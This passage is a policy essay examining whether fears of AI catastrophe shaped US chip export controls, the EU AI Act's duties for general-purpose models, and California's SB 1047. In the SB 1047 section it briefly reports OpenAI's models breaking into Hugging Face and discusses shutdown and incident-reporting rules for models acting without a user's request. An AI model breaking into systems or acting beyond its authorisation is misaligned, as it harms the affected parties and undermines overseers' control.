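The bureau put the 2022 rules into force before the public could comment. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, later told Congress that it had chosen its legal basis partly so that it could do this. Skipping consultation is normal for export controls, because the 2018 law on them exempts such rules from the usual procedure, and the bureau did the same when it loosened the controls in 2026. The haste is therefore weak evidence of securitisation, though the scale of the 2022 rules was exceptional.

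### The people and the money

In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (Jacobin, 2023), Jacob Davis makes the critics' case in detail, arguing that public documents show longtermists were key players in the controls, which most commentators had attributed to protectionists and China hawks. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is one of our most important moral duties, and many longtermists think preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best ways to do it.

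Much of Davis's evidence concerns careers. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and was chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the United States in its 2021 final report to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. (Davis wrongly dates this advice to 2019.) One of the commission's members, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was the first director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2020 he asked a House committee for multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. He then held senior White House posts on technology and national security while the administration prepared the rules, and later became chief executive of RAND, a large policy research organisation.

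Others took similar routes. Saif Khan, a CSET researcher, called for chip controls in Senate testimony in March 2021 and joined the National Security Council the next month. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance at the Oxford institute, wrote a CSET brief on export controls in 2020 and later ran for Congress with longtermist support.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, and it funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The article discloses this and still criticises the foundation's network, though it spends much more space on OpenAI, Meta and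 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It mistakenly includes model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among the things the 2022 rules restricted. The error matters here because weights first came under control in January 2025, when officials were much more worried about AGI.

Davis's article started an argument among effective altruists, whose movement supplies much of the money and staff for longtermist causes. One respondent rejected most of the article but agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls, and found the growing tension with China fairly concerning. The respondent also thought that Davis had no evidence that the rules had wrecked supply chains, and that it was too early to call the controls a failure because the gap between the best chips and those China could legally buy would widen.

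Participants argued longest over whether Schmidt belonged in the story. He had talked about existential risk and funded some of the same causes, but his defenders had never seen him argue that the far future deserves priority. They thought he saw AI much as an earlier generation saw the atomic bomb, as something dangerous that America should have first. Another participant found this too convenient, and replied that outsiders can reasonably judge longtermism by its results if organisations that longtermists founded keep becoming competitors in an arms race.

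Both points are fair, but neither settles what caused the policy. Even without Schmidt, Matheny and CSET had written proposals well before October 2022. But the jobs people held show that they had access, not which of their beliefs motivated them. Matheny worried about human extinction and also wanted to preserve American dominance in AI. Khan told the Senate that democracies should lead in chips, and in the same testimony recommended working with China to avoid "races to the bottom".

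### How a safety worry becomes a case for containment

Transformer reports that after ChatGPT came out, the ideas spread among Biden's advisers that AGI might be only a few years away, that it might arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that nobody could ever close. Together, these ideas make a strong argument for restricting chips immediately. If AGI is close, the chips China buys this year matter more than those it learns to make in ten years. If AGI arrives suddenly, a lead of a few months could be enough, and if that lead is permanent, there is little value in coming second.

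In the previous section's worked example, a rival's victory did a fifth as much harm as an AI catastrophe. The belief in a permanent lead has the largest effect on that example. An official who thinks permanent domination by the Chinese Communist Party would be as bad as the catastrophe has to lower the threshold for restraint from 0.4 to 0.08. Chip controls then look urgent even to an official who would rather not race.

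Because these ideas caught on only after ChatGPT, they can't have done much to produce the October 2022 rules. The ideas fit the later rules better. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended licensing worldwide and controlled the weights of the most advanced models for the first time. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while making it available to buyers who accepted safety and security conditions.

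Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest public version of the argument in "Situational Awareness", a long essay published in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI fired him. He compared AI to the atomic bomb, predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would soon understand the significance of AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power supply to stay ahead. He also defended this lead on safety grounds, arguing that a country comfortably ahead could take time to make its systems safe and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

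Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this plan assumes too much. China would have to do nothing while America built a superintelligence. Washington would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. Washington would also have to want safety rules after it had won, and they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly would not protect Americans from a dictator of their own, even though Aschenbrenner's great fear was permanent totalitarian rule.

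The essay also helped make the case for Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, which he started soon after publishing it and which invested mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. According to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026), the fund had reached $45 billion before it collapsed in July 2026. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but few people had such a direct financial stake in US policymakers believing it.

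### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei's version is closer to neoconservatism proper. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from RAND. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly while denying its rivals the necessary chips. It would then offer other countries a share of the economic benefits if they moved towards liberal democracy. Those that refused would face a coalition with much stronger, AI-equipped armed forces.

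Kristol and Kagan's 1996 programme combined military supremacy with the active spread of democracy, and the entente does too. But the entente relies on a coalition instead of American power alone, and on inducement backed by superior force instead of invasion. After the Iraq war that is a real difference, though people in the countries under this pressure might not think it a large one.

Amodei's entente proposal is poor evidence that catastrophic scenarios drive policy. He wrote it two years after the first controls, so it justified a policy that already existed. It mainly addresses the danger of an authoritarian government winning the AI race, not of people losing control of AI. Like the entente, Biden's January 2025 rule gave trusted buyers access and shut out adversaries, but the conditions that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe concern safety and security, not whether a country is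 democratic.

### Whether China is racing

All of this depends on the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are racing to build advanced AI and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. Transformer dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's government announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. Companies have since used the race narrative to win defence contracts and fight state safety laws.

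There is little public evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first. Its main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on using AI throughout the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state attempt at AGI would require. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models lead to AGI and think a machine would need a body to get there. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but Transformer estimates that Chinese companies invest a fraction of what American laboratories do.

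Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The controls were meant to deprive Chinese companies of chips, so low spending on computing may reflect the controls rather than a lack of ambition. Published plans can't rule out a secret programme. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for the same conclusion, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they were independent.

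Better evidence came from Chinese customs policy in 2026. Washington had begun to license sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best, and Beijing restricted imports of it to encourage firms to buy Chinese processors. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Beijing would be unlikely to leave them there if it expected AGI within two or three years, but it might if it expected a long contest and wanted its own chip industry for it.

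### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would be a mistake even for people who want America to prevail, for three reasons. First, America might lose. Second, the race might start a war, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the obvious place for it to begin. Governments can't count their rivals' AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so they may misjudge who is stronger, and a government that fears falling permanently behind has a motive to strike first. Third, people might lose control of the technology, whichever side built it, because competitors under pressure cut the time for safety work, keep their findings secret and stop cooperating.

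To show how a race distorts judgement, they quote a warning that officials may come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind. Two of the warning's three writers have also urged the United States to lead in AI. Schmidt's commission recommended the two-generation lead, and Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

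Rendall and colleagues use the risk of catastrophe to argue against the hawks. They suggest two modest remedies, bringing Chinese experts into international safety forums and sharing methods of controlling AI, much as the United States shared with the Soviet Union technology to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches.

Rendall and colleagues' argument is more directly about racing than about chip controls. They fear that the narrative of an AI race will push China into a race it hasn't joined. Chip controls could slow the race overall, or they could convince Beijing that one is under way. So far the controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking. The two presidents agreed in September 2026 to open a line of communication on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November they promised more cooperation on AI, a few days after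 Washington had tightened the controls again.

### Would the controls have come anyway?

Washington had several reasons to restrict chips that did not depend on fears of AI catastrophe. The AI Now Institute traces the defence establishment's renewed interest in semiconductors to events in 2016, and politicians' interest to the pandemic shortages. A 2025 essay in Phenomenal World describes the controls as part of an economic nationalism that Trump began and Biden completed. It argues that rivalry with China helped to justify expensive industrial policy after Biden's social programme failed in Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented its October 2022 rules as building on restrictions it had placed on particular companies in the preceding months.

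Washington would therefore probably have imposed some controls on advanced chips even if nobody there had ever read about existential risk. The breadth of the 2022 rules is harder to explain without that influence. They covered whole classes of chips and the machines that make them, whereas a government worried only about weapons could have concentrated on military buyers. This approach is close to what Matheny and CSET had proposed, and it fits the view that computing power in general decides who leads in AI. But officials who thought any chip in China might end up with the army would have designed the same rules, so the record supports at most the claim that people with a background in existential risk made the controls broader, and possibly earlier.

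The change of government in 2025 offers a partial test. The Trump administration kept the race narrative but appointed officials who doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, who led White House AI policy, thought America would win if the world ran on American technology, which meant selling more of it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Commerce Department abandoned Biden's worldwide licensing two days before companies had to comply.

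In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American users, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, bureau head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster.

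| Date | Change | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Weapons, military planning, human rights abuses |
| October 2023 | Stricter thresholds; more countries; Chinese-owned firms abroad | Companies had designed chips to fall just under the limits |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licences; first controls on model weights | Keeping advanced AI from malicious actors |
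| May 2025 | Trump's officials decline to enforce the January rule | It would have stifled American innovation |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200-class chips | Protecting American leadership in AI |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries; limits on foreign data centres serving Chinese firms | Smuggling and remote access to chips |

Strict controls and belief in imminent AGI thus came and went together, as one would expect if the belief had mattered. But other things changed at the same time, so the belief's effect is hard to isolate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months and was on close terms with Trump, who also wanted a trade truce with Xi Jinping. Biden's and Trump's officials both said they were trying to win a race with China but took opposite approaches to chip exports, so the race narrative alone is a poor guide to chip policy.

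Nvidia and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against tighter controls, which shows that these companies lost from the export controls. American laboratories that compete with Chinese ones, including Anthropic, had more to gain, though in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic's models. Chinese chipmakers also gained, because they faced less American competition at home.

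Few chips reached China at first after the loosening. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips of that generation in the quarter that ended in October. In November it stopped shipping them without explaining why.

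By then a scandal had changed the politics. Huang admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former employer, the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, was a large Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened. Meanwhile, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued the rule on smuggling and foreign data centres. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Treasury and the State Department helped to draft it, which suggests that Commerce had lost some control of the policy. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that Trump told Fox News that week that China might be allowed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years.

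Congress may take the decision away from him. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad, another would require exported chips to be trackable, and the third would tighten the limits on chipmaking equipment. None is law yet, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The supporters include Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the left of her party, and Jim Banks, a Republican. Both senators questioned Huang at a hearing on 3 December, pressing him about chips diverted to China and about whether American buyers should come first. In Eastland's account, neither mentioned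 superintelligence.

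## The 2023 extinction statement and the EU AI Act

The critics' claim about neoliberal policy is easier to test in Europe than in Washington, because the European Union spent three years writing a general law on AI and left a record of each draft. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were still amending it when the best-known warnings of AI catastrophe appeared.

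### The letter and the sentence

The first warning was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", and wrote that decisions about such risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits and liability for the harm AI causes.

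By early May more than 27,000 people had signed. The institute's list of prominent signatories is mostly academics, led by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, with a few businesspeople such as Elon Musk. It does not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

All three did sign the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released on 30 May. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, but no leader of Meta. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in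 the release that governments should confront the extinction risk while dealing with immediate risks such as misinformation. But the statement proposed no policy, so a company head could sign it without accepting any rule. It drew immediate suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether it was a marketing ploy.

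At a G20 summit in September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called it telling that even the makers of AI wanted politicians to regulate it (*Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, 2023). A few days later she read the extinction sentence aloud to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (2023).

### AlgorithmWatch's claim

Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, builds an argument around that speech in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. The argument begins in December 1953, when the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that might lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to respond by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. Experts for Meta and YouTube also asked for more research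 in court in March 2026, where the companies were accused of designing addictive products.

Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have found a new method. Instead of casting doubt on a harm that researchers have documented, they draw attention to one that has not happened. Even the nuclear industry, which had real catastrophes to worry about, always played the danger down. The argument then runs in four steps:

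1. Until a few years ago, official documents about AI, such as the US government's in 2016 and the Commission's in 2021, dealt with proven risks and never mentioned the collapse of society.
2. In 2023 executives warned about the end of civilisation while politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. This made present harms look small and implied that only the makers of AI could control it.
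3. In September 2023 von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed.
4. A few months after that, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act.

The argument doesn't require a conspiracy, and Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. The article cites a precedent from 2013, when Musk promoted the hyperloop, a theoretical system of passenger capsules. Kayser-Bril says the hyperloop was meant to stop a high-speed railway in California. The article also points out that none of the executives who asked for a pause in March 2023 paused. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but the heads of the three leading laboratories had not asked for a pause.

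The third step misdescribes the speech. In the roughly 350 words between the extinction sentence and the voluntary rules, von der Leyen thanked Parliament for its work on the AI Act, urged it to adopt the law "as soon as possible" and proposed an international scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change. She then asked European companies to follow the Act's principles voluntarily until it came into force. She was using the warning to speed up a binding law, with voluntary commitments as a temporary measure.

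### What the draft contained before the warnings

The first step is accurate. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal defines the risks as risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI and require little of everything else. It also promised to do no more than "the minimum necessary", and relied on the EU's power to build a single market. So the proposed Act was already market-friendly two years before anyone in Brussels quoted an extinction warning.

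The essay *A law for foundation models* explains that sorting AI by its use left a gap in the original draft of the AI Act. EU product safety law starts from what a product is for. A foundation model, a large general model on which other companies build their own products, has no single purpose, so the draft didn't cover it. Lawmakers would have had to deal with this gap even if they had never thought about extinction.

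The national governments were the first to try to regulate general-purpose AI under the Act. In the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), adopted on 6 December, they agreed that some of the requirements for high-risk systems should also apply to general-purpose AI, but left the details to a later measure. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, had already objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the Act's whole approach.

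The same Council text bears on present harms because it excluded national security, defence and military uses from the Act and set out when police could use live facial recognition in public places. The following October, Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), an open letter from several organisations, urged Parliament's negotiators to resist pressure to weaken the rules on policing, migration and national security. The groups were opposing exemptions that governments had wanted since before the warnings.

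### How the duties for the largest models got in

ChatGPT did more than the open letters to reopen the draft AI Act. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT's arrival had led members of Parliament to rethink their text and postpone a committee vote due on 26 April 2023.

The pause letter had some effect. That month the twelve MEPs steering the Act, from the Greens to the national conservatives, published an open letter (European Parliament, 2023). They agreed with the pause letter's core message that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They promised rules within the Act "specifically tailored to foundation models" and asked von der Leyen and President Biden to call a world summit. On 11 May two committees agreed a text with duties for the providers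 of such models, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). The extinction statement came out 19 days later, so it cannot have been the reason for those duties.

People with other worries also wanted the duties. In August, Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023) reminded the negotiators of their promise and of a brief in which more than 60 AI experts had advised on how to regulate foundation models.

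### Who fought them

After Parliament's vote in June, European companies argued in an open letter headed *Artificial Intelligence* that heavy regulation of foundation models would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". Open-source developers warned in LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* that the new requirements could stifle open research, which they thought essential to both safety and competition.

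The serious threat came in November, when Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text. Spain, which chaired the Council, had proposed two tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, rejected this in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish a model card, which describes a model's capabilities, its limits and its results in tests for bias and security. There would be no sanctions at first, and governments would consider them only if companies repeatedly broke their codes of conduct and failed to correct the breaches.

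The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself", and that Europe needed its own companies in the global race. The Decoder reported that Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, wanted to regulate applications so that Europe could compete at the top level. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' change of course to pressure from domestic AI companies. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the dispute put the whole Act at risk and that one official in Parliament called the governments' paper "a declaration of war".

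Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, listed supporters and opponents of the Act's rules for these models. Mistral, a French developer, complained loudly about the cost of compliance, and the trade association DigitalEurope opposed dividing the rules into two tiers. Bengio, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Now Institute supported the rules. AI Now thinks talk of extinction flatters the industry, but it wanted the same rules as the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. So did the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms. Luccioni and LaCroix expect costly safety rules to favour the largest laboratories, which would give the alliance reason to object. But most small firms build on other companies' models. If the law ignores the model's maker, the duties fall on the small firms, and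 the makers often have enough bargaining power to set the contract terms.

The Stanford researchers also estimated the cost of their own version of the basic duties. They judged that most items, such as stating a model's size or its permitted uses, would cost almost nothing, and asked companies that disagreed to say which items were expensive. Their estimate left out lawyers' fees, which may be a large part of the cost for a small company.

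None of this opposition relied on warnings of catastrophe. The companies and governments that fought the duties behaved much more like the tobacco executives of 1953, playing down the product's danger and calling the proposed rules untested. OpenAI is a harder case. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category, and Altman had since signed a warning of extinction. This gives some basis to Kayser-Bril's suspicion of double-dealing. But OpenAI had also played down danger by telling the officials that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

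The fourth step is also partly right. In November 2023 the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but, in Taylor Wessing's judgement, weakened regulation overall. However, the compromise came out of a dispute about foundation models, so if von der Leyen's Commission was weakening any rules that month, they were the ones closest to the catastrophic scenarios.

### What the Act requires

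The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law in 2024 with fines and two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. All providers of these models have to document them. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. As a concession to advocates of self-regulation, providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice.

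Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, has a much longer list of dangers than the one from 2021. It now includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Bias, disinformation and threats to privacy are on the same list.

The warnings probably had more influence on which models fall in the stricter tier. The Stanford researchers wanted this to depend on a model's demonstrated effect on society, measured for instance by how many people or high-risk applications use it. The Act instead presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the Commission can designate other models. Computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do, which is what matters to someone afraid of an AI takeover, while someone worried about discrimination would care more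 about how many people the model affects.

The European Commission's (2025) code of practice, which has separate chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, leans further in the same direction. Its safety chapter names four risks that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, though companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

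### The delay of 2026

The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
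| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, biometrics and border control | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 |

Lawmakers also loosened some rules permanently. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure it. Fewer components now count as safety components, a classification that can make a system high-risk. But lawmakers also banned systems for making images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent, and they let more companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained a larger enforcement role.

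The official reasons for the delay were practical. The technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities meant to check companies, and this made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* places the change within the EU's wider simplification agenda. The regulation's preamble also presents the changes as help for small and growing companies that leaves the level of protection the same. But a job applicant rejected by a badly tested program in early 2027 will plainly have less protection than under the original schedule.

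Von der Leyen had set out much of that agenda earlier in the speech that Kayser-Bril criticises, before she came to AI. She promised to cut companies' reporting obligations by 25 per cent, described an independent competitiveness check on every new law, and announced that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, would write a report on European competitiveness. She justified these plans by the needs of business, not by the risk of extinction.

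### Displacement or addition

The warnings added rules alongside those on present harms. Their effect was modest, since the Council had already begun to cover general-purpose AI, ChatGPT had made the gap obvious, and Parliament's committees acted before the extinction statement was published. Without the warnings, the Act would probably still have included duties for large models, but perhaps with less on weapons and loss of control and a different test for which models count.

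By December 2026, the duties closest to catastrophic scenarios apply, but many of those on present harms do not. This is roughly what one would expect from Kayser-Bril's argument. A simpler explanation is that the systemic-risk duties fall on a handful of companies, under one office in Brussels that already had a code to work from. The high-risk duties affect thousands of employers, schools and suppliers, and depend on standards that were still unfinished and on authorities in 27 countries. The same amendment also banned "nudifier" apps, so lawmakers had probably not lost interest in present harms.

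Displacement is more plausible in the last weeks of the 2023 negotiations. Negotiators spent much of their time that November on foundation models, while rights groups were trying to save the limits on police and border surveillance. Parliament might have held out for stronger limits if less time had gone to Mistral's complaints. But the governments had wanted exemptions from those limits since 2022, and their own late opposition to the model rules used up the time.

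## State AI safety laws and the campaign against them

The warnings of 2023 led European lawmakers to add a few duties to a law already in progress, while in California, groups that feared catastrophe sponsored a whole bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024 to stop the most advanced AI models from causing mass casualties. States had room to act because Congress had passed no general law on AI. The bill is a good test of the charge that planning for AI catastrophe serves neoliberal policy, because it would have bound the largest AI firms and many of them had to take a public position on it.

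### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, covered very few models. A model had to take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered adapted versions of those models if the adaptation cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar amounts.

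Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity

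The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm. Before release, it had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Each year it had to have an outside auditor check its compliance and a senior officer sign a statement about it. Developers had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, including any in which a model acted without a user's request in a way that made critical harm more likely. Such behavior seemed remote in 2024 but much less so after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

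If a violation caused death, injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. A company that had spent $200 million on computing power risked a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for later ones. The bill also protected whistleblowers, created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models whose members could have no financial interest in the firms it regulated, and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute. These measures are hard to reconcile with a preference for light regulation and private provision.

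### Who lobbied, and what they said

According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047's sponsors were the youth group Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Other supporters had different concerns. The Verge's list of supporters includes the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Newsom had just signed two laws against unauthorised digital replicas of performers. A group of celebrities, many of them SAG-AFTRA members, thanked him and wrote that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone".

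Most of the industry opposed the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying against it or belonged to trade groups that were, though it cautions that members don't always agree with their trade group. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set up stopsb1047.com, which claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter saying that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others might misuse their software. Wiener called this "categorically false". Both firms claimed to be defending small companies against market leaders who wanted to shut out competition, but both owned stakes in OpenAI, itself a market leader. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely reports that Andreessen Horowitz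 also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

Other critics had better arguments. The AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024). Opponents generally complained that the bill regulated models instead of their uses, and that its vague wording might make developers liable for what customers did with their models. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists free-market organisations such as the R Street Institute among the opponents. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that amendments could not save the bill, and cited companies' voluntary commitments to the White House as evidence that a national approach was better. Assembly staff answered some of the more exaggerated claims, pointing out that the bill did not create a licensing system or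 put a kill switch into models that people downloaded.

OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, opposed the bill on more unusual grounds. Its letter (OpenAI, 2024) agreed that advanced models could raise chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but argued that these were matters of national security and so belonged with the federal government, not California. It added that federal rules would help America keep its lead over China, and suggested that states work on bias in hiring and on deepfakes. Critics of AI warnings say that companies talk about catastrophe so that governments will neglect present harms, but OpenAI was asking a state to address present harms and leave catastrophe to a Congress that had passed no law on it. The letter still used a catastrophic scenario to resist regulation, which gives the critics' broader suspicion some support. *SB 1047 final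 takes and also AB 3211*, a blog post, challenged OpenAI to say whether it would support an identical federal law.

Anthropic had asked for changes, and legislators adopted many of them in August. Its chief executive also signed the extinction statement, and the company came closer to acting on it. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Several prominent Democrats disagreed, including Nancy Pelosi and eight members of Congress from California. A letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but said its basic design still had substantial problems.

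### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

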